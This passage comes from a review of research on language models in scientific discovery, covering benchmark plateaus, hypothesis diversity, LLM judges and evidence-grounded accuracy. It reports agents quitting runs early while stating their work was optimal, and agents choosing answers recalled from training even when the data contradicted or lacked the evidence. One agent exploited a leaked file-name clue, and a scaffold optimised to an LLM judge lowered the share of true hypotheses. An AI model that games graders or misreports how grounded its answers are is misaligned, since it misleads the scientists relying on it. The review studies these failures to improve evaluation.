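| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Materials | 486 | 0.75 (GPT-5) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 (GPT-5) | 0.58 | 0.60 |

All of these scores are below GPT-5's 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, but the tests don't share a scale, so we can't use the gap to measure how much worse a model does on research than on exam questions.

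Even scores within the benchmark are hard to compare. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to ingredients that could make it) and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from NMR spectra. One retrosynthesis question is to pick the poorest of four possible transformations, so a guess has a 25% chance of being right. One NMR question is to work out the complete structure of a compound with 13 carbon atoms, 12 hydrogens, an oxygen and a selenium from its signals, so a guess has almost no chance. Still, 0.23 is low for a scenario that gives partial credit for similar structures, and the agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study also had trouble with spectra.

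### More reasoning, larger models and new releases

Reasoning before answering improved performance. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 share a base model, but only R1 reasons before it answers. V3.1 scored 0.65 and R1 scored 1.00 on deciding whether a molecule meets Lipinski's rule of five, a guideline for whether a drug can work as a pill. Accuracy also rose with model size in all four fields, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to the full GPT-5.

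The evidence for a plateau in reasoning time is that raising GPT-5's effort from medium to high added at most 0.02 to its score in three fields and 0.07 in chemistry. *Supplementary Information for "Evaluating LLMs in Scientific Discovery"* lists the change for each scenario. About 0.06 of the 0.07 gain in chemistry came from three small scenarios: identifying peaks in mass spectra, estimating redox potentials and reasoning about reaction mechanisms. These have 28 questions in total, and GPT-5 answered seven more of them correctly at high effort. If every chemistry question counted equally, the gain would be only about 0.03.

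Scores on individual tasks also changed while the overall scores stayed flat. In materials science, GPT-5 gained 0.17 on general knowledge and lost 0.19 on working out the dimensions of a crystal's repeating unit from X-ray data. More reasoning is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at the crystal task. GPT-5 can't be set to give the same answer every time, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The data are equally compatible with a plateau and with a small gain that the benchmark is too coarse to detect.

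Song and colleagues point out that the newer GPT-5 did only slightly better than o3 overall and scored more than 0.075 lower in eight scenarios. Averaged over all scenarios, GPT-5 scored 0.66 and o3 0.63. But the two models came out four months apart, and a gain of 0.03 in that time is not obviously stagnation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64, compared with 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was also about four months older, although different reasoning settings may explain part of that gap.

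The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5-chat is better evidence for a plateau. Both scored 0.49, although GPT-5-chat came out more than a year later, and neither model reasons before answering. OpenAI's improvements in that time showed up on these questions only when the model could reason first.

### Mistakes that models share

If leading models fail on different questions, a laboratory can improve accuracy by combining them. For example, if five models each answer 60% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right 68% of the time. If all five miss the same questions, combining them doesn't raise accuracy above 60%.

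Song and colleagues compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from four companies. Across scenarios, the scores of any two models had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.98 in physics, 0.82 to 0.92 in chemistry and 0.39 to 0.91 in materials science. These correlations alone don't show that voting among the models would fail, because even models with completely independent mistakes would all do worst on the hardest scenarios.

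Results for individual questions are more informative. All four models missed the same 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, so a vote among them could get at most 18 right. Song and colleagues suspect that the shared mistakes come from similar training data.

Faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern, because every competent model would be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Some of the benchmark's answers could well be wrong. In the 140 questions on materials safety, a molecule counts as hazardous if a database lists the relevant hazard code for it, so a flammable compound that nobody has classified would count as safe.

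The researchers also built a set of 86 questions from the two in each scenario that the leading models missed most often. Those models all scored below 0.12 on it. GPT-5-pro, which uses far more computation per question and costs 12 times as much as GPT-5, got 19 right (22%), including nine that none of the other models got right. The comparison favours GPT-5-pro because the researchers chose questions that the other models missed. But the nine correct answers show that at least some of the shared failures were real mistakes rather than errors in the answer key, and that extra computation could still fix them.

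### Whole projects

Song and colleagues also ran eight research projects as searches. The model proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a program scores them. The best candidates go back into the prompt, and the model proposes variations on them. The table shows five of the projects, with the strongest conventional method in each comparison.

| Project | Measure | Best language model | GPT-5 | Conventional method |
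|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis routes | Targets solved, out of 100 | 60 (GPT-4o) | 53 | 83 |
| Drug-like molecules | Search score for one target, 0 to 1 | 0.87 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Proteins | Average best score, 0 to 1 | 0.87 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crystals | Stable, unique and new | 55% (GPT-5) | 55% | 3% |
| Equations of motion | Accurate outside the range of the training data | 52% (GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1) | 52% | 3% |

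The crystal comparison gives the language models an advantage because they started from known stable structures. Even so, models were useful in several projects, and the best model varied by project.

The models sometimes succeeded in areas where they had done badly on the questions. No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes, which are molecules in which a metal atom is surrounded by other chemical groups. But GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could all search 1.37 million of these complexes for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. Each found it from all five random starting sets, in fewer than 100 proposals. GPT-5-chat did not find it from any of the five.

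Song and colleagues attribute this result to serendipity and a sense of which direction to search in. Feedback probably explains much of it. A benchmark question gives the model one chance to state an exact property, while in the search the model receives the true value of every proposal and can try again. The questions also covered other properties, such as spin states, so a model could fail them and still pick roughly the right chemical groups to try.

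The reverse happened with synthesis routes. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis questions but solved only 53 of 100 targets when it had to plan a whole route. A route works only if several consecutive steps are valid, and only 29% of GPT-5's proposed steps were. GPT-4o, a much older model, solved the most targets of the five language models, 60, but each model had only one run, so the difference of seven targets could be luck.

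### Scores from 2026

Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, so its plateau has been shown only for models from 2025. Evidence on whether the plateau lasted has to come from other benchmarks, and most of them suggest it did not.

In DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues measured single-attempt success rates of 0.9% for GPT-5.4 and 21.7% for its successor, GPT-5.5. On *SPM-Bench* (2026), which tests knowledge of microscopes that scan a surface with a fine probe, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 0.745, 0.863 and 0.936. So close to the maximum score, the next release can't gain that much again, and its results may look like a plateau for that reason alone. GPT-6 Astra also did far better than older models in Lee and colleagues' integrity checks.

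One exception is *SciDesignBench* (2026), where a model has to find a design, such as a drug dose or a heat exchanger, that produces a desired result. With one attempt per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, at 29.0%, ahead of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. New releases evidently don't improve every scientific skill at the same pace.

Longer reasoning has continued to improve results in at least some work by agents. Scale Labs reports that GPT-5.5's pass rate on one of its benchmarks rose from 27.6% at low effort to 45.1% at the highest setting, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 29.3% to 47.2%. Each model gained about 18 points while producing four to five times as much output, or roughly eight points per doubling of output. On the same benchmark, a new generation of models adds 8 to 20 points, so a user could sometimes gain as much from a higher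 setting as from a new model.

These results don't directly contradict Song and colleagues' finding that performance stays flat from medium to high reasoning effort. The questions in that study call for a single answer, and a model that lacks a fact can't recover it by thinking longer. An agent can use extra effort to run another test and correct its work.

### Agents that stop improving during a run

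The evidence on long runs comes mostly from software and machine learning, where a program can score every intermediate result. *AREX-2* (2026) tested models on 188 coding problems with five hours each. It reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, with a score of 44.7, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash after three, with 39.1. The paper's own system, AREX-2, rose from 65.9 at two hours to 70.7 at five and was still improving in the last hour. AREX-2 ran in a scaffold optimised for it, so the difference may not come only from the model.

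An average score can also flatten because some agents stop early. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 runs by seven models on 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent ended the run itself, typically after about a third of the allowed time. Its score then stays fixed, which lowers the average rate of improvement. Zheng and colleagues calculate that early stopping accounts for 28% of the late flattening in the average curve, and that slower progress by agents still working accounts for the rest.

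The agents stopped while improvements were still possible. When one quit, the researchers compared it with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and kept going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points by the deadline, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had raised their score.

Stopping early also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21% of their allotted time, and they made the smallest gains per hour allowed but the largest per hour worked. Part of this reversal arises because all the models progress fastest in the early hours. When Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over the same early period, GPT-5.5 still ranked third and Gemini 3.1 Pro first.

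Some agents keep using tokens (words or parts of words) after they stop making progress. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which several agents tried to speed up a program for graphics chips. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens out of a budget of one billion. After that, the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. The scaffold restarted stalled agents inside their old conversations, where they had already concluded that nothing was left to do.

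Zhang and colleagues built a scaffold that starts every session afresh. It stores the best solutions and measured results. One agent reads a summary of these and assigns experiments to other agents, which don't see the full history. With GPT-5.5 on four large programming tasks, the scaffold trailed its best rival after 175 million tokens but led on all four after 700 million. Each of these comparisons used one run per system because long runs are expensive. On a separate task with three runs per system, every run of the new scaffold beat all nine rival runs.

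*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports a similar result with another model. Three scaffolds used GLM-5 on the same machine-learning tasks. Two largely levelled off, while the third started more slowly but kept improving. If the plateau depends on the scaffold, the model's ability can't be its only cause.

Score ceilings can also be misleading here. On the standard problem of packing 26 circles into a square, four scaffolds came within 0.000000001 of one another by 5 million tokens. There was almost nothing left to gain by then, so a graph of the next hundred million tokens would look flat.

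Agents can keep improving without finding new ideas. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied seven frontier models on 36 long research tasks and found that the strongest solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model, so a second run may help more than a longer one if it tries something different.

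## The range of hypotheses models propose

The variety, novelty and truth of the ideas that models propose are easy to confuse. Variety is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, novelty is how much an idea differs from what people have already proposed, and truth is whether an idea is correct. Ten different explanations for a gardener's tall tomato plants could all be familiar and false.

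### Why more samples bring fewer new ideas

Suppose a model has 50 possible ideas about a problem, and each sample is equally likely to be any of them. One sample has a 98% chance of missing a particular idea, so the chance that 100 samples all miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, 100 samples therefore contain about 43 of the 50 ideas, and another 100 samples add only about six more.

Real models make this worse because they produce some ideas more often than others. Most samples repeat the common ideas, and the rare ones hardly ever appear. If five of the 50 ideas share 90% of the probability, 100 samples contain only about 14 different ideas: the five common ones and nine of the other 45.

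The expected number of different ideas in N samples is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over all the ideas, where p is each idea's probability in a single sample. An idea with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 7,000 samples to have an even chance of appearing.

A model can propose ideas that reviewers rate as novel and still repeat itself often. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas for research on language processing. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 per topic, according to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. But when 79 researchers reviewed ideas without knowing their source, they judged the model's ideas more novel than those of human experts.

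### Counting the hypotheses a model misses

To measure how many valid hypotheses a model misses, researchers need a complete list of them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, a benchmark first released in October 2025, use three kinds of puzzle for which a program can produce that list:

- Causal diagrams: the model learns which parts of a network respond when somebody disturbs one part, and proposes diagrams of what affects what.
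- Stacked blocks: the model sees some stacks from above and proposes how high each one is. With three stacks of one to three blocks, there are 3³ = 27 valid answers.
- Inheritance rules: the model sees whether two parents and their offspring have a trait, and proposes a logical rule such as "the offspring has it if either parent does".

The model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Coverage, which the researchers call recovery, is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model finds. A model that gives the same correct answer ten times to a puzzle with ten valid answers has a validity of 100% and a coverage of 10%.

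The table shows coverage for seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. Only the three strongest took the larger tests.

| Model | Causal diagrams, 6 parts | Causal diagrams, 160 valid | Blocks, 27 valid | Blocks, 125 valid | Inheritance rules, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 71% | 99% | 75% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% | 95% | 65% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 79% | 37% |
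| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | – | 85% | – | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | – | 49% | – | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | – | 14% | – | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | – | 6% | – | 11% |

In the two larger tests every proposal was valid, so all of the lost coverage came from repeats, which a test of validity alone would have missed. Such a test would also have ranked GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on the hardest inheritance rules (68% against 65%), although GPT-5 found more than three times as many of them.

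"Collapse" is too strong a word for the drop in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Chen and colleagues use it. They explain the drop with the mathematics of independent samples. A model that drew independently 160 times from 160 equally likely hypotheses would find only 63% of them on average. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found more, probably because the prompt included their earlier proposals, which they could then avoid.

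More samples did not reliably help. With three times as many samples on the hardest inheritance rules, coverage rose by 2 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1 point for GPT-4o and 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding samples to a run can't lower its coverage, so the falls must come from differences between runs. The test is therefore too noisy to rule out a modest gain.

The models also stuck to simple rules. In one comparison, none of the seven found any valid inheritance rules with more than three logical operations. When the researchers asked for rules of each complexity in turn, four models found some of these more complex rules, and Grok 4 did best with 17%. But total coverage fell for three models, including GPT-5. The method also divided the samples according to the true number of rules at each level of complexity, which a scientist wouldn't know.

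### Variety in real research questions

Researchers can compare a model's hypotheses with those of the scientists who worked on the same question, though nobody can list every valid hypothesis for a real research question. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, using 121,640 preprints from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle behind each preprint, and 26 models, seven of which reason before answering, proposed hypotheses without seeing the scientists' own. Preprint authors then rated some of the proposals, and 5,259 of the 6,749 who took part provided usable ratings.

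To measure variety, the researchers used software that places texts with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space. Hypotheses from models that don't reason before answering clustered tightly. Those from reasoning models were more spread out, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. Hypotheses from different companies' models were as similar to each other as those from the same company's models, so using models from several companies may add little variety.

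This result favors reasoning models, but the measure is crude because it can't distinguish a pair of hypotheses that propose different mechanisms from a pair that propose the same mechanism for different molecules.

Models differed more clearly from people on null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. One social science puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would have no effect, because those feelings come from stable identities. GPT-4o and o3 both predicted effects.

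Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly every model proposed one for fewer than 0.4%. In 91% of the papers where the authors proposed one, no model did. The gap remained when models could read the paper's introduction or search the web.

This gap is easy to overstate. It is less than one paper in a hundred, because people rarely propose null hypotheses either. The authors also had knowledge the models lacked, including preliminary results, so some may already have seen signs that the effect was absent.

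It is unclear why models propose few null hypotheses. One possible reason is that journals publish few null results, so models see few in training. Later training to please users could also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. This training cut the number of null hypotheses by 71% for one small model and 91% for another, but raised it by 3% for a third.

### Attempts to widen the range

Having several agents discuss a problem might produce more varied ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (April 2026), mainly with DeepSeek-V3. In each discussion, a group of agents with different roles considered a research topic and wrote one proposal together. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set. Experts who compared pairs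 of sets agreed with the score 87% of the time.

Going from three agents to seven raised the variety score only from about 3.1 to 3.3, an increase of roughly 5% to 8%. The researchers stress that variety per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but most of that fall comes from dividing by more agents. The figure would have dropped to 0.44 even if total variety hadn't changed. The small total gain is better evidence that enlarging the group adds little variety. A group writes one proposal regardless of its size, whereas four extra agents working alone would have written four more.

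How the agents worked together mattered more than their number. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers, with no leader, scored 8.1 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.7. An LLM judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. Discussions also began with more variety when the agents first wrote down ideas without seeing each other's. Similarly, Chen, Tong and colleagues cite research showing that people who brainstorm in a group produce fewer ideas than people working separately, partly because it is hard to think of ideas while listening.

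A different prompt can widen the range of hypotheses more than a larger group can. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) gave 50 research problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, asking first for solutions directly and then for solutions from other fields. With either prompt, 150 answers to a problem contained 86 to 98 different solutions on average. However, the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct solutions, was only 5.8 with the first prompt and 8.3 with the second, so many of the solutions counted as different were close variants.

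In the first step of their own method, the model lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, and finds another field with the same relations. In the second, it looks for a solution there. When the problem was to locate the source of electrical signals in the brain, one analogy was with earthquakes, since both send waves through uneven material to sensors outside. The model suggested an algorithm that locates earthquakes by comparing when waves from pairs of them reach the same station.

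The analogies raised the Vendi score to about 16. An LLM judge considered 50% to 69% of the resulting solutions novel, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 38% when the prompt just asked for solutions from other fields. People also chose the analogy-based solution as the more novel one in 78% of pairs, but they considered it a reasonable approach only 67% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also used the analogies to build solutions to four biomedical problems. One beat all the existing methods they compared it with at predicting which cells communicate. These four successes show that such ideas can work, but we can't tell from them how many of the others would.

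### Facts that appear once in training

An idea that goes beyond a model's training data may be a discovery or a mistake. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues argue that the same property of that data makes both more likely.

In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated language model must make false statements at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. They call these facts monofacts. A high share of monofacts suggests that the training data are missing many other facts. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala treated all unseen statements as equally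 likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no way to discover new facts.

Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that some unseen statements, which they call the frontier, are plausible but uncertain. If the frontier statements a model produces have an average probability γ of being true, then

expected discoveries ÷ expected false frontier statements = γ ÷ (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5 there is one false statement for every discovery, and at γ = 0.1 there are nine. This ratio is little more than a restatement of the definition of γ, so it doesn't show that models are bad at choosing what to propose. A model that chose better would propose statements more likely to be true, and so produce fewer false ones per discovery.

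The paper's upper limit on discovery makes a stronger claim:

chance of a discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + a small sampling term),

where β is the highest probability that any frontier statement has of being true. With a monofact rate of 0.2, a β of 0.5 and perfect calibration, at most about 10% of a model's statements can be discoveries.

The researchers tested the link to monofacts by training two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on datasets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. In the first test, the models had to give the formula of a material with certain properties. The correct formulas first appeared in a database after the training data cutoff. In the second, the models had to find the single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of activity in three cell types. Only an exact match counted as a discovery.

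In both tests and for both models, discoveries increased with the monofact rate. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, false answers increased too, as the theory predicts. The link remained when every dataset contained the same number of chemical systems (sets of elements, such as hydrogen and oxygen), so more varied training data does not fully explain it. The link disappeared when the model trained on the same data three or five times, which also made its calibration worse.

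In the theory, a monofact is a statement that occurs once, but the materials test counted chemical systems that occur once, and the DNA test counted sequences with no close relative in the data. The results are good evidence that isolated examples help a model generalise, but weaker evidence for the exact limits, which depend on quantities that the researchers say are hard to estimate.

### Judging and choosing hypotheses

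If a wider search produces more false ideas along with the good ones, somebody has to choose among them, and language models did this poorly in Bao and colleagues' study. Three models, including o4-mini Deep Research, rated the same hypotheses as the scientists, but their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.3 to 6.2 and 6.7 to 4.4 respectively. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so the study can't show which were better.

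Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same idea repeatedly and found only moderate consistency. A judge can't agree closely with ratings that change from day to day. Scientists' preferences may also narrow the range of ideas they test. In Bao and colleagues' survey, a hypothesis's likelihood of being true affected scientists' willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did.

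LLM judges did much better in *HypoArena*, a benchmark of hypotheses made before the conclusion is known. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 research papers, accident investigations, financial analyses and similar documents. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses from the remaining facts. An LLM judge then made pairwise comparisons among these hypotheses and a reference answer taken from the human-written document.

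Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above the human-derived reference, and the other 12 models ranked below it. GPT-5.4 had extracted and reworded the human hypotheses, so the ranking did not directly compare models with human writing. The reference did best on safety investigations and worst on social science. Giving models a set of structured analysis techniques had mixed effects, from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6.

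When experts judged 1,500 of the comparisons, their ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.98 with the judge's. This is compatible with the low correlations in the survey, because ranking 15 models averages over many comparisons, so errors on single hypotheses mostly cancel. But a scientist choosing what to test next needs accurate judgements of single hypotheses. Agreement on the ranking was also much weaker in biomedicine, and neither the judge nor the experts checked whether the hypotheses were true.

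In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) could check whether the generated hypotheses were true because they used two machine-learning datasets that already contain the result of every possible experiment. A typical hypothesis is that changing one part of a small neural network helps more when another part has a certain setting. On the main dataset, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims (11%) were true. The researchers registered their main tests in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

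When Claude Sonnet wrote ten hypotheses at once, 79% were true. When it drafted 30 and then selected ten in a separate step, 83% were true. To measure how the claims did against other models' expectations, Yang and Shi scored each claim 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false, then subtracted the probability that the other models gave it. Selection raised the total score by 1.77 per run. In later checks, selection also beat picking at random from the same drafts.

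It isn't clear why selection worked. The researchers told Sonnet to keep claims that it believed but expected other models to doubt. But when they asked it about the claims separately, it rated only 27% of the kept claims as at least 55% likely to be true, compared with 45% of the dropped ones. Most of the gain came from about ten claims that recurred across runs, and the result covers one model on one dataset.

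Yang and Shi optimised a scaffold to score well with an LLM judge that rated hypotheses on novelty and quality. The judge's scores rose for all three models on both datasets, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%.

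## Why standard tests miss these failures

Grading against an answer key is safer than using an LLM judge because good writing doesn't affect the score. But an agent can match the key without drawing any conclusion from the data.

### Correct answers that don't come from the data

Suppose an exam asks which metal is in a white powder and offers lead, copper, nickel and cobalt. Students can answer correctly without testing the powder. One might recall that the teacher uses lead every year. Another might eliminate the other three metals because their salts are usually coloured. A third might pick at random, with a 25% chance of being right.

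Repeating the test exposes lucky guesses, because a random guess changes from run to run. But an agent that recalls the answer or eliminates the other options can give the same correct answer every time, and so can still have a high Pass^k.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a test of an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, on data from a study of the human hamstring tendon. The agent had to say which gene the study had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The correct answer was PECAM1, a standard marker of these cells, but the researchers had deleted PECAM1 from the data. The agent noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it, calling it "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

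### Three edited versions of the data

Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it follows the evidence in the data. The answer should stay the same when an edit leaves the evidence intact, change or come with a warning when an edit removes the evidence, and switch when the evidence supports another option.

They tested this on questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they registered in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. For the tendon question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the option with the largest difference is the supported answer.

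They then made three edited versions of each dataset:

- Evidence kept: they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the donors. The statistic still pointed to PECAM1.
- Evidence withdrawn: they deleted PECAM1, so nobody could calculate the statistic for it.
- Evidence reversed: they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the statistic pointed to PAX7.

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every edited file to check that the edit had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file, so the researchers passed every file, including the originals, through the same cleaning program to remove such accidental clues. The agents had no internet access.

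### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet three conditions. The agent answers correctly on the original data. When the evidence is gone, it changes its answer or states that the data can't support one. When the evidence is reversed, it switches to the newly supported answer. In symbols,

EGA = P[a(E) = c, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W), and a(R) = r].

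Here E, W and R are the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The agent's answer is a, the benchmark's answer is c, and the answer that the reversed data support is r.

For the tendon question, c is PECAM1 and r is PAX7. Six agents made a total of 16 runs on each version. On the original data, all 16 runs answered PECAM1, so accuracy was 100%. After the deletion, all 16 still chose PECAM1, but Claude Haiku 4.5 warned in each of its three runs that the data did not support an answer. On the reversed data, Haiku's three runs and two of GPT-5.6-Terra's switched to PAX7. Only Haiku's runs met all three conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%.

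The other runs suggest how the agents reached the answer. In the two GPT-5.6-Terra runs, the agent chose PAX7 when PAX7 had the right profile but PECAM1 when no option did, apparently by elimination. In the remaining 11 runs, the agents seem to have recalled PECAM1, since they gave that answer whatever the data contained.

The table shows the results for all 18 questions that Zhang and Li could test. Biomni, a biomedical scaffold, ran each question once instead of three times.

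| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| Claude models together | 95% | 83% | 77% | 61% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
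| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | – | 72% | 67% | 39% |

The Claude models could answer 83% of the questions from the text alone, so the data raised their accuracy by only 12 percentage points. Chance explains little of the low evidence-grounded accuracy, because the models gave the same answer in 98% of repeated runs on unchanged data and in 98% of runs on data with the evidence kept.

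Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it sometimes changed its answer after a withdrawal without including a warning that anything was missing. When the measure also required this warning, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. Six agents are too few to establish that weaker models follow evidence better.

The Claude models kept 77% of credit after withdrawal partly because the agents had to choose one of the options. In 84% of the runs that warned about the missing evidence, the agent still named the benchmark's answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57% of the withdrawn runs and never on intact data, and their credit after withdrawal fell to 31%. A benchmark could add such an option with almost no effort.

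The extra option helped much less with reversed evidence, where it isn't the right answer. The share of credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li prove that no grader can establish evidence grounding from a single run. Two agents can produce the same code, notes and answer on the original data even if only one of them follows the evidence and would change its answer if the data were reversed. A grader that sees only the original run must give both agents the same grade, because it receives the same material from each.

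The proof applies to any grader, even a human expert with the full trace. It rules out certainty, but a trace can still be informative. For example, if an agent never opened the data file, its answer can't have come from the file. Runs like Claude Opus 5.5's on the original tendon data are harder to judge because they look like careful analysis. Only the runs on edited versions of the data showed that the model would have answered PECAM1 regardless.

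LLM judges did no better than the benchmark's own score. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each read a shortened trace along with the benchmark's answer and scored the run. On reversed data, a run that followed the evidence outscored one that ignored it only 12% of the time with the Claude judge, 10% with the GPT judge and 11% with the benchmark's own score.

This part of the test puts the judges at a disadvantage because they had the original answer key and nobody told them the data had changed. A normal benchmark doesn't reverse its data, so it wouldn't penalise agents in this way.

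The withdrawn data provide fairer evidence. After the researchers deleted a gene called TMPRSS2 from the data, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it was missing and described its answer as "a low-confidence extrapolation". The Claude judge still gave the run 6 out of 10. When the researchers told the judge that matching the answer key was not enough, the score dropped to 2. With that instruction, the Claude judge also preferred the runs that followed reversed evidence in 83% of cases, and the GPT judge did so in 73%.

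In runs on reversed data, the Claude models reported that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they switched. A benchmark that collected these reports could identify many ungrounded answers without editing any data.

### Shortcuts on hard exam questions

Recall and guessing also inflate scores on science questions that come without a dataset. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used a panel of language models to identify solutions that replaced an essential step with a shortcut, such as recalling a formula that the problem asks the solver to derive. The share of correct answers that used a shortcut ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44% for GPT-4.1.

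Excluding correct answers that relied on shortcuts changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, just ahead of Kimi K3 with 46.9%. Without those answers, Kimi K3 led with 41.7%, and GPT-5.5 fell to third with 38.0%.

The true shares could be higher or lower than the panel reported. Ren and colleagues describe the reported shares as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found in a separate sample. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. With those error rates, the panel would overstate any true share below about 30%, and it reported less than 30% for every model except GPT-4.1.

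Some of the shortcuts are also good ways to find an answer. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the sixth root, tried primes close to it and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model avoided the number theory the problem was meant to test. But multiplying the primes proves the answer is right, whereas no such check supports a chemical structure that a model merely remembers.

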